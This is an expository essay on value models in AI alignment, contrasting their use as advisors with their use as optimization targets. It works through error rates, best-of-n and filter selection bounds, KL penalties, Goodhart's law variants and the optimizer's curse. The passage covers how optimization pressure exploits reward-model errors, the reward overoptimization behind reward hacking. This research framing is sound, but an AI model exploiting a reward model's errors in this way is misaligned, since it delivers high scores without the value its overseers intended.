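# Value models as advisors and as optimization targets

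## What a value model estimates, and two ways of using it

A value model is a learned model, today usually a language model, that scores options by how much people would approve of them after careful reflection. The options can be chatbot replies, hospital triage decisions or budget items. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, became interested in value models because nobody has managed to write human values down as rules that a machine could apply. They also found that language models predict human verdicts on particular cases fairly well.

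A person can consult a value model by using it to rate or filter options that came from somewhere else. A person can also maximize it, by searching for the option that scores highest or by training another system to produce high-scoring options. These uses require very different amounts of trust in the model, and most published accuracy figures come from tests that resemble the first use.

Suppose a charity has a year's budget to spend on clean water, and its staff have written three spending plans. The director wants to know what the trustees would think of each plan if they had a month to study it with help from an engineer and an accountant. The trustees have only one afternoon, so the director uses a value model to rate the plans.

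### What the score is an estimate of

The director wants the verdict the trustees would give after the month, which may differ a good deal from what they would say this afternoon. Idealized approval is the approval a well-informed person would give an option after considering it at length. The wording follows Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who proposed an approval-directed agent. For every action open to it, the agent estimates the rating its human overseer would give "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest estimate. The overseer almost never does consider the action at length, so the rating is a fact about what would happen if he did, and nobody can look it up.

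Nick Bostrom calls this general approach indirect normativity in *Superintelligence* (2014). Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry *Indirect normativity* describes it as an attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Bostrom argues that our present understanding of what we want, or of what is right, is probably deeply flawed. Specifying values directly would build in those flaws, so he suggests leaving part of the thinking to a system that is better at it. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* sets out a stronger thesis, that "What is right?" is already a question about the result of extrapolating our own decision-making in directions such as "What if I knew more?". Using a value model doesn't require that thesis, since the director can care about the trustees' considered view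 without holding that it settles what is right.

An option's true value, $V$, is the idealized approval it deserves. Its score, $U$, is the value model's estimate of $V$. Nobody observes $V$, so any check on $U$ has to use a stand-in, typically the judgment of a few people who thought about the option for a few minutes.

### Two ways of building a value model

The quicker way is to describe good values in words and ask a language model whether an option meets the description. In MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas, philosophers wrote 10 to 30 weighted criteria for each dilemma, and a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, answers yes or no on whether a response meets each one. The written criteria are part of the value model, and careless ones produce errors that a better judge won't remove. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that 44% of the human-written rubrics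 broke MoReBench's own requirement of generality. Rewriting them to meet it raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, with the same judge.

The description can also come out of a conversation. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, had 21 people explain what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a small simulated orchard, and another 9 explain how a self-driving car should act in a dilemma. Each participant criticized a few examples. A language model then proposed features that might explain the criticism, suggested others, and prompted the participant to respond. The conversation went into the prompt of a second language model, which judged each new case by whether it assigned a higher probability to the word "respectful" or "disrespectful". Each participant also labelled 50 test scenarios, and the method predicted those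 labels 9–12% more accurately than a version without the reflective dialogue. The samples are small, and the participants all came from one university. The dialogue also gave the model more text about each person, so reflection may account for less of the gain than the design suggests.

The other way is to train a model whose output is a single number. Annotators see two options at a time and choose the better one, which people find easier than giving marks out of ten. To get from choices to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If options $i$ and $j$ have rewards $R_i$ and $R_j$, the probability that an annotator prefers $i$ is

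$$\Pr(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(R_i-R_j)/\beta\right)}$$

where $\beta > 0$ sets how noisy the choices are. With equal rewards the probability is 50%. If $i$ is ahead by $\beta$ it is 73%, and if $i$ is ahead by $3\beta$ it is 95%. Real moral comparisons can be about as noisy as the middle case: in *Discerning What Matters*, a 2025 assessment of moral competence in language models, nearly three quarters of raters on average chose the same winner when they compared two pieces of moral reasoning. Training puts the model's own outputs in place of $R_i$ and $R_j$ and adjusts the model until the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices the annotators actually made. Developers call the result a reward model.

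The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to every reward changes none of the probabilities, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. A director who wanted to reject all plans below some score would first have to find out what plans at that score are like.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, built reward models this way from Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them, which gave 300,000 comparisons in the largest dataset. To have a known standard to check against, they used a much larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters, as the annotator. Each response appears in only one pair, and one comparison gives very little information about it, so a reward model has to learn features that good responses share and apply them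 to responses that nobody has compared.

### What an error rate measures

An error rate is the share of options from a stated source that the value model misjudges. For a source $D$,

$$\varepsilon_D = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\text{the model's verdict on } x \text{ differs from the reference verdict}\right]$$

A tester estimates it by collecting human verdicts on held-out cases, which played no part in building the model, and counting the mismatches. For a reward model, the verdict is usually which of two options scores higher, and an error is a pair in the wrong order. Sampling noise is a minor problem, since with 500 cases and 11% mismatches the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. People drop the subscript $D$ when they quote the number, but it can matter a great deal.

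*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 on 500 short cases from ETHICS, an older benchmark of moral judgments, with 100 cases from each of five domains. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each case, and their majority verdict served as the reference. The models matched it on 88.3–88.9% of cases, while the annotators agreed with one another 88.1% of the time. This comparison slightly favors the models, because a majority of three is steadier than any one annotator and so easier to match, but the result is still impressive.

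The 11% figure applies only to that mixture of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an error rate of about 6% on deontology cases, which ask whether an excuse releases someone from a duty, and 18% on justice cases. Gemma 12B, a small open model, was wrong on 9% of the commonsense cases. On the utilitarian cases, where it had to say which of two outcomes was better, it was wrong 49.5% of the time, about the same as random guessing. A charity that knew only Gemma's average over the five domains (about 21%) would greatly underestimate its error rate on welfare trade-offs, which make up most of a spending plan.

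Changing only how a case is presented can change the number. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers shifted when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave 14 models the same 100 everyday dilemmas and varied only how the models learned the ethnicity and gender of the person involved. Decisions against that person were 4.4 percentage points more common when the models had to work these out from a logic puzzle than when a label stated them. A description of where the cases come from therefore has to include their format, because a test set that differs from real use only in format can still give the wrong error rate.

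### Do language models predict considered judgment?

Researchers have worked on predicting moral verdicts for several years. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, whose developers trained it on 1.75 million human moral judgments, mostly from US crowd workers. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), a sceptical paper, reports an early result for GPT-3.5: its ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at .95 with people's ratings. Even with a correlation that high, a model's ratings could still be consistently too harsh or too extreme. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions an example of overly extreme responses, in which larger models matched people's aggregate preferences about self-driving car accidents but expressed them almost deterministically, while people were more divided.

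*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human verdicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. It compares the share of people who judged each action acceptable with the share of "acceptable" verdicts from ten language models. Where at least 90% of commenters agreed, the models came close to the human share. Where commenters split nearly evenly, the GPT models were off by about 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, often because they gave the same verdict, usually "acceptable", nearly every time. Some of these disagreements might go away if the commenters thought longer. For the rest, there is no single $V$ to estimate until someone decides whose approval counts.

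All of these reference verdicts are fairly quick ones. Deliberative polls come closer to idealized approval: organizers survey people, give them balanced information and a chance to argue, and survey them again. As *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) explains, theorists expect this to produce more considered judgments. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used one such poll, in which 526 US voters took part in 2019, to test whether models can predict the change. They gave five models the voters' demographic profiles, had them answer survey questions as those voters, showed them balanced policy briefings, and asked again. (GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions for all 526 voters. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 of them for the same voters, and the other three models answered 20 for samples of 100.)

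No model matched the real voters. On five questions about supporters of the opposing party, the real voters became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile by 0.50. The simulated voters from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B moved in the right direction but five to seven times as far, and DeepSeek V3's barely moved. GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, where its voters moved the wrong way on 12 of 47. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess as a control, GPT-5.1's and Gemini's voters both became less hostile by 0.75 points, over three times the human change, so some of the movement has nothing to do with arguments.

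This is probably too harsh a test of value models. Simulating a particular voter is harder than judging a plan, and the voters met for discussion while the models in the main test only read. It is still the most direct evidence here on whether language models can predict people's considered views, and it is much less encouraging than the 89%.

### From rating to training

Suppose the director accepts an error rate of one in ten. What that means for the charity depends on what happens to the scores.

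The mildest use is rating, in which the model scores each option and a person decides what to do with the score. MoReBench uses GPT-OSS-120B this way. Filtering goes further, because the model removes options before anyone sees them. Blair and colleagues built a system that gives the yes-or-no verdict a filter needs, although they only tested it in the laboratory. Language models that moderate online content act as filters in practice. Both uses treat the model as an advisor, meaning that the options are produced without regard to its score.

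Another use is best-of-$n$, in which someone draws $n$ options from a source, scores them all and keeps the top one. Aouad and colleagues do this with responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The last use is training, in which a developer adjusts a policy, the model that produces the options, so that its outputs score higher on average. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train ChatGPT, does this with a reward model. Developers commonly limit how far the policy may move from its starting point, because true value can stall or fall if they push the score too far (a case of Goodhart's law).

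Training clearly uses the value model as a target, since the score shapes what the policy produces. Best-of-$n$ is harder to classify. The options are still generated without using the score, and if the director adopts the best-rated of the three staff plans, she is doing little more than taking advice. But with a very large $n$, she is searching for a high score.

Now suppose she has a program that writes a million spending plans overnight. The value model scores them all, and in the morning she gets the top scorer. Assume that the program writes the same kinds of plans as the staff, in the same proportions. Then both sets of plans come from the same source, or base distribution, and the value model, with its parameters unchanged, has the same error rate on both.

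With the three staff plans, the director should expect 0.3 wrong ratings on average. If the errors are independent, there is a 73% chance that all three ratings are right. In the overnight batch, about 100,000 plans have a wrong rating, and the program chose the plan with the highest rating. The 10% error rate is the chance that the model misjudges a plan picked at random. Because the program picked the overnight plan for its high rating, the director can't work out from the error rate alone how likely that rating is to be wrong.

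## How strongly each use selects among options

The error rate leaves out how the director's plan was chosen. Write $D(x)$ for the probability that the source produces plan $x$, and $P(x)$ for the probability that the director ends up adopting it. If $m(x)$ is 1 for a plan that the value model misjudges and 0 for any other plan, then

$$\text{chance of a misjudged choice} = \sum_x P(x)\,m(x)$$

Replacing $P(x)$ with $D(x)$ gives the error rate, so the two are equal if she picks a plan blindly. Any other rule makes her more likely to pick some plans and less likely to pick others, and the favored plans may be the misjudged ones.

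Most misjudgments do little damage. If the model underrates a good plan, the charity loses an opportunity. A bad plan with a mediocre score rarely wins. The more serious misjudgments are traps, which are harmful plans that score well. For example, a plan for cheap boreholes might reach more villages per dollar than any rival but omit that the district's groundwater contains arsenic. If a tenth of the model's misjudgments are traps, then traps make up a share $e$ = 1% of the base distribution.

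### The most a choice rule can multiply a risk

Suppose that a choice rule makes no plan more than $c$ times as likely as the source does, so that $P(x) \le c\,D(x)$ for every $x$. Adding this up over the set $T$ of all traps gives

$$P(T) = \sum_{x \in T} P(x) \;\le\; c \sum_{x \in T} D(x) = c\,e$$

The chance of choosing a trap is at most $c$ times the share of traps in the base distribution. The director can use this bound without knowing what the traps look like or how the scores go wrong.

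The value of $c$ depends on the rule:

- If a filter passes a share $q$ of the plans and the director picks at random among those that pass, each passing plan becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before. So $c = 1/q$.
- In best-of-$n$, a plan can win only if it turns up among the $n$ draws. The chance of that is at most $n\,D(x)$, so $c = n$.
- A full maximizer goes straight to the plan with the highest score. If the source would produce that plan once in a trillion draws, $c$ is a trillion, and no general limit exists.

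Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, who train agents on data that some other policy collected, use the same kind of ratio. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it single-policy concentrability, the largest factor by which any situation-action pair occurs more often under the policy the researchers want than in the data. A value near 1 means the data came from a policy close to that one.

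In the worst case, every trap outscores every other plan. A filter that keeps the better-scoring half of the plans then keeps all the traps, so they make up 2% of what remains. Best-of-3 picks a trap if any of its three draws is one, which has a probability of $1 - 0.99^3$, or about 3%. With best-of-100 the probability is 63%, and with best-of-1,000 it is over 99.9%. The value model and its error rate are the same in all four cases.

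The bound for best-of-100 is 100%, which is true but uninformative. The bound can also be far too pessimistic, because it assumes nothing about how the model scores harmful plans. If their scores were distributed like those of other plans, all of these rules would pick a harmful plan 1% of the time. If the model scored them all at the bottom, even the lenient filter would remove them. Whether errors collect at the top has to be measured for each model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) makes the same point about systems that generate many answers and submit one. Choosing at random among accepted answers gives the average accuracy of everything the checker accepts, while choosing the top scorer gives the accuracy of the highest-scoring answers, which may be higher or lower.

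The gain from a longer search shrinks while the risk keeps growing. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the winner of best-of-$n$ outscores a fresh draw from the source with probability at most $n/(n+1)$, which is 99.0% for $n = 100$ and 99.9% for $n = 1{,}000$. Going from 100 plans to 1,000 would raise the director's chance of a trap from 63% to near certainty, even though the best of 100 was already almost sure to outscore an ordinary plan.

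### Why small probabilities stop being small

*Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) gives a version of this without a value model. A random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which also counts numbers below −4.) Among a million such numbers, about 32 exceed 4 on average, so the largest almost always does.

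He also shows that the result of strong selection can depend on a tiny difference in the scoring rule. If you draw ten numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499, it will be close to 0 or 1 with about equal chances, and using 0.501 instead will rarely change which number you keep. With a very large number of draws, some numbers will be extremely close to each end, so the one furthest from 0.499 is almost certainly near 1, and the one furthest from 0.501 is almost certainly near 0. Similarly, two value models whose difference no ordinary test would detect could usually rank the same plan highest among ten, but rank plans at opposite extremes highest among a million.

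Garrabrant concludes that strong optimization needs the precision of a mathematician, who cares about the difference between 99.99% and 100%, even to get a roughly correct answer. The bound gives a rough estimate of how much testing that would take. Suppose that the trustees gave 500 random plans the full month of study and found no traps. This rules out, with 95% confidence, a trap share above about 0.6%. For best-of-3, the chance of a trap would then be at most 1.8%, which the charity might accept. To get the chance down to 1% for best-of-1,000, the trap share would have to be below 0.001%. Showing that by random sampling would take about 300,000 plans without a single trap, which nobody will do at a month per plan. Other evidence could help, such as an understanding of why the model makes its errors or a deliberate hunt for traps, but accuracy on a few hundred cases can't show that traps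 are rare enough.

### Measuring selection in nats

Researchers usually describe the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio $P/D$ over the options that the rule chooses:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, D) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{D(x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A rule that leaves the base distribution unchanged has a divergence of 0. A filter that passes a fraction $q$ of the base distribution multiplies the probability of everything it passes by $1/q$, so its divergence is $\log(1/q)$.

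For best-of-$n$, give each plan a rank $t$ between 0 and 1, the share of the base distribution that scores below it. A random plan's rank is uniform. The highest of $n$ ranks falls below $t$ only if all $n$ of them do, which has probability $t^n$. The winner's rank therefore has density $n t^{n-1}$, and this density is also the ratio $P/D$ at rank $t$. It reaches its largest value, $n$, at the very top, which agrees with $c = n$. Averaging its logarithm gives

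$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n t^{n-1} \log\left(n t^{n-1}\right) dt = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The table adds this measure to the example with 1% traps that outscore everything else.

| Choice rule | Largest ratio $c$ | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter passing half | 2 | 0.69 | 2% |
| Best-of-3 | 3 | 0.43 | 3% |
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 3.6 | 63% |
| Filter passing 1 in 100 | 100 | 4.6 | 100% |
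| Best-of-1,000 | 1,000 | 5.9 | over 99.9% |
| Best-of-1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 12.8 | almost 100% |
| Filter passing 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 100% |

Beirami and colleagues showed that the best-of-$n$ formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a source with two equally likely outputs. The better output's probability can rise only from 50% to 100%, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is nearly exact when the source is unlikely to produce the same output twice in $n$ draws. If no output has a probability above one in a billion, for instance, their result puts the gap at $n = 1{,}000$ below 0.002 nats. Long texts from a language model will usually meet this condition. A program that can write only 50 different plans wouldn't, and taking the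 best of a million draws from it would be no more dangerous than reading all 50 and taking the best.

KL divergence is convenient, but it can put rules in the wrong order. In the table, the filter that passes half the plans has a higher divergence than best-of-3 but a lower chance of a trap. The filter weights all plans in the top half equally, while best-of-3 favors the very top, where the traps are. Other measures give the largest ratios more weight. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives bounds for the Rényi divergences, a family of such measures. As the order of the divergence increases, the paper's bound for best-of-$n$ approaches $\log n$, which is the logarithm of $c$.

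Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods. In their experiments, which a later section covers, reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimization. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting the score, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior a great deal and add little divergence. In the trap example, best-of-3 has a KL divergence of 0.43 nats and picks a trap 3% of the time. A policy with the same divergence, all of it from making traps more likely, could produce them about 20% of the time. A KL figure therefore gives a much looser upper limit on the chance of a trap than $c$ does.

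### When a filter selects as hard as a search

Filtering with a value model only removes options, but it becomes less cautious as the share that passes shrinks. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats taking the first sample that falls in an acceptable set as a form of optimization, whose KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the share of samples in that set. An entry on optimization at GreaterWrong likewise counts a one-in-a-million result as 19.9 bits of optimization, or 13.8 nats. That is slightly more than best-of-a-million, and more than the roughly 10 nats that OpenAI could typically apply through reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall.

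The director could easily build such a filter without noticing. The overnight program gives her a million plans, and she sets a minimum score and raises it until the list is short enough to read. If she stops when one plan is left, she has run best-of-a-million. In the worst case above, even a cutoff that leaves 10,000 plans would leave only traps, because there are about 10,000 traps and they all score higher than the rest. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). It works like a filter with the pass share fixed in advance, so $c$ can't rise in this way.

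A lenient filter can also mislead if good options are rare. Suppose only one plan in ten is good, and the model accepts 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. Good plans that pass make up 9% of all plans, and so do bad plans that pass, so half of the accepted plans are bad even though the error rate is 10%. The bound gives the same answer, because 18% of plans pass, which makes $c$ about 5.6, and 5.6 times 9% is about 50%.

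More draws don't improve this. If the director generates $N$ plans for one brief and picks at random among those that pass, Iyengar's formula for the chance of ending up with a good one is

$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

where $s$ is the chance that a plan passes and $a$ the chance that it passes and is good. The bracket is the chance that at least one plan passes, and it goes to 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction $a/s$ stays at 50% throughout. Compared with a search for the top score, this is reassuring, since a filter with a fixed cutoff doesn't get worse as the number of plans for the brief goes up.

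The problem can get worse across many briefs, because the hard ones need the most attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied programs that language models wrote for HumanEval, a benchmark of coding problems. They kept sampling until a program passed the benchmark's own tests, then ran it on a much larger set of tests to check whether it worked. A working program earned 1 point, a faulty one that had passed the first tests lost between 0 and 8 points depending on the setting, and a problem with no passing program earned nothing. With realistic penalties for faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even though computation was free. For weak models with a high penalty per fault, the best number could be zero. Coding tests and value models fail in different ways, but a plan that passes a value model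 only after several others have failed also seems to deserve more suspicion than one that passes early.

Asking several value models instead of one would help if they made their mistakes independently. If three models each wrongly approved 1% of plans, independently of one another, a majority would wrongly approve only about 0.03%. In practice, models share many mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Adding judges can even make the accepted answers less accurate, if majority voting raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, another question set.

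### Low average error and a large loss

So far an error has been all or nothing. Developers more often measure how far off the scores are, and the gap between the average error and the loss after optimization is just as wide. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze a language model as the source and an imperfect reward model as the score. They define the reward model's error $\varepsilon$ by its mean squared error on responses from the source:

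$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[(U(x) - V(x))^2\right]$$

The loss that interests them is regret, the amount by which the chosen response falls short, in true value, of what a good comparison policy would produce. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) connects the error to the option chosen:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,|U(x) - V(x)| \;\le\; \varepsilon \sqrt{C}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\frac{P(x)}{D(x)}\right]$$

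Here $C$ is the average ratio over the chosen options, so it can't exceed the largest ratio $c$. For best-of-$n$, $C$ is $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about $n/2$. The error on the chosen option can therefore grow like the square root of $n$ while the error on the source stays fixed.

This can happen even when the typical error $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would look excellent in a test report. Suppose the model scores 99% of plans exactly right and overrates the remaining 1% by 0.5, which is enough to put them on top. The mean squared error is $0.01 \times 0.5^2 = 0.0025 = \varepsilon^2$. Best-of-100 picks an overrated plan 63% of the time, so the chosen plan is overrated by 0.32 on average, close to the inequality's ceiling of 0.35. If instead 0.25% of plans are overrated by the full 1.0, the mean squared error is again 0.0025, and best-of-400 overrates its choice by 0.63 on average.

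Huang and colleagues prove the general version. For any small error $\varepsilon$ and any sufficiently large $n$, there is a source and a reward model for which best-of-$n$ has regret of at least about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Good responses aren't especially rare in these cases, so the regret isn't due to a poor source. It comes from responses that the source seldom produces and the model scores much too high, which are likely to turn up when $n$ is large. The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are typical, and mean squared error may be too crude a measure for real reward models. Still, in one of their tests on grade-school math problems, accuracy rose with $n$ at first and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising.

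They also show that some choice of $n$ is reasonably safe. A larger $n$ makes a good response more likely to be among the draws but also makes the errors worse. The $n$ that balances these effects scales as $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, again up to logarithmic factors, so cutting the error to an eighth lets $n$ grow about fourfold. But the right $n$ depends on the error for the particular prompt, which the developer usually doesn't know.

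Better algorithms also have limits. Huang and colleagues show that any method that works from the score and samples of the source has, in some cases, a regret of at least a quarter of $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^*}$, where $C^*$ is the average ratio for the comparison policy. $C^*$ is large when that policy relies on responses the source rarely gives. If the overnight program hardly ever writes an outstanding plan, the value model's small errors make it hard to recognize one, however the charity uses the scores.

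### What a penalty for drifting can guarantee

In training, developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the base distribution, and the kind of penalty makes a large difference. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each option's base probability by a factor proportional to $\exp(U/\beta)$. On a scale from 0 to 1 with $\beta = 0.05$, the factor for an option that scores 1 is about 485 million times the factor for one that scores 0. Huang and colleagues instead penalize the $\chi^2$-divergence, which is half of $C - 1$ in their definition. The factor then rises only in proportion to the score, and at the same $\beta$ no option becomes more than about 20 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. They prove that this penalty, with a suitable $\beta$, achieves the lowest regret any method can guarantee, up to a constant. The KL-penalized policy can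 miss that level.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a KL penalty works depends on the reward model's errors. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, loosening the penalty lets the best policy reach an arbitrarily high true value. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high score with no more true value than the base model. For example, suppose a policy gives 1% probability to an option that the base model produces once in a million draws, and otherwise behaves as before. Its KL divergence from the base model is 0.08 nats. For a one-in-a-billion option, the divergence is 0.15 nats. If the rarer option scores a hundred times as high, choosing it multiplies the gain in score by about a hundred but less than doubles the penalty. The policy's behavior is unchanged the other 99% of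 the time, so its average score can rise sharply while its average true value hardly moves.

Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of the reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, which is reassuring for current training. They caution that heavy tails are common in real-world quantities and that future sources of reward may have them.

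## Regressional Goodhart: selecting for the errors in the score

A director who picks the highest-scoring of many plans is using the score as a target. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

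The law doesn't say why this happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

- In regressional Goodhart, choosing by an imperfect score also selects for its errors, so the chosen option is worse than its score says.
- In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches options unlike those on which people observed the relation between score and true value, and the relation no longer holds there.
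- In causal Goodhart, the chooser raises the score by a route that leaves the true value alone. Staff who notice that good plans tend to be long might pad the weak ones.
- In adversarial Goodhart, somebody with other goals exploits the choice rule. A contractor might find out what the value model rewards and write bids to match.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the simplest and most fundamental Goodhart effect, because every inexact score produces it. How much harm it does depends on the distribution of the errors.

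### How much of a high score is error

Write the error as $X = U - V$. Suppose that across the base distribution $V$ and $X$ follow independent normal distributions, and measure both from the average plan, so that each has mean 0. Now split the true value into a part proportional to the score and a remainder:

$$V = kU + R$$

Choose $k$ so that $R$ is uncorrelated with $U$. Because $X$ is independent of $V$, the covariance of $V$ and $U$ is just $\mathrm{Var}(V)$, which gives

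$$k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

All of these quantities are jointly normal, and for jointly normal quantities zero correlation implies independence. So the score tells the director nothing about $R$, which averages 0, and

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = k\,u$$

A plan's expected true value is its score multiplied by $k$, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between plans.

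If both variances equal 1, $k$ is one half. The highest of three draws from a standard normal distribution averages 0.85. Scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the winner of best-of-3 averages a score of 1.20 and a true value of 0.60. For best-of-1,000, the winner averages a score of 4.58 and a true value of 2.29. Choosing by $V$ itself would give an average true value of 0.85 from three plans and 3.24 from a thousand.

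The director is disappointed both times, and more so after the longer search. She still gains from searching longer, because a higher-scoring plan always has a higher expected true value. Choosing by the value model's score gives her 71% of the expected gain she would get from a perfect judge, whether she reads three plans or a thousand. That percentage is the correlation between score and true value, $\sqrt{k}$, which doesn't depend on $n$.

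A model with $k = 1/2$ puts a random pair of plans in the wrong order 25% of the time. One that misorders only 10% of pairs has a correlation of 0.95. When it picks the best of 1,000 plans, the winner's true value averages 3.08, compared with 3.24 for the perfect judge. If all errors were like this, a low error rate measured on ordinary plans would be a good reason to trust the model in a large search too. The traps in the earlier example did much more damage because they all had scores at the very top.

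### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider an analyst who estimates the value of several alternatives, takes the estimates at face value and picks the highest. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the analyst should expect the chosen alternative to turn out worse than its estimate. In their simplest example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three alternatives all have a true value of 0 and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is entirely error.

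The curse weakens when the alternatives' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for this case after an error was found in their simulation. If the true values are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (first reported as 0.22), and the analyst picks the best alternative 73% of the time. If the true values are 3 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07, and the analyst picks the best alternative 98% of the time.

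Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods before acting on them, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In the normal case, this means multiplying each score by $k$, which the director can estimate by comparing scores with considered verdicts on a sample of plans. A statistician's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), mentions an article from a year after Smith and Winkler's that also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In this method, the analyst uses all the alternatives together to estimate how far to adjust each one.

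When every plan has the same $k$, shrinking doesn't change which plan wins, because half of a higher score is still more than half of a lower one. Shrinkage helps when the director compares the winner with something the model hasn't scored. Suppose the charity could instead renew last year's program, which the trustees have studied and know to be worth 3. The winner of the overnight search seems better with a score of 4.58, but shrinkage lowers its estimated value to 2.29, so she should renew.

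Shrinkage can also change the ranking if the model judges some plans more reliably than others. Suppose that 500 plans are familiar, with an error variance of 0.25, and 500 are novel, with an error variance of 4. The true values have variance 1 in both groups. The best-scoring novel plan scores about 6.8, and the best-scoring familiar plan about 3.4. If the director goes by raw scores, she will nearly always take a novel plan, with an expected true value of 6.8 divided by 5, or 1.4. If she first shrinks each group by its own factor, she will usually take a familiar plan, worth about 2.7. Ordinary regressional error halves her gain here, and she could have prevented that by measuring the error separately for each kind of plan.

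Pooling the two groups in the example also makes the errors non-normal, with a larger share of extreme values than a normal distribution with the same variance. This effect is stronger when reliability varies more from plan to plan.

### When the errors have heavier tails

When true value and error are both normally distributed, the winner's score is part true value and part error, because one very large deviation is much rarer than two moderate ones. Suppose a plan scores 6, and the true value and the error each have variance 1. A true value of 3 with an error of 3 is about 8,100 times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 6.

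*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Kwa and Thomas, 2023) compares this with quantities whose probability density is proportional to $\exp(-\sqrt{|x|})$, which falls off much more slowly. With these, a plan with a true value of 0 and an error of 6 is 2.8 times as likely as one with 3 of each. At a score of 100, a true value of 0 and an error of 100 is 63 times as likely as an even split. A very high score then comes almost entirely from true value or almost entirely from error, whichever has the heavier tail.

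They turn this into a theorem, with optimization modeled as conditioning on a score above some threshold $t$. It assumes that $V$ and $X$ are independent. The error must be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a tail that falls more slowly than any exponential. The tail of the true value must also be lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor:

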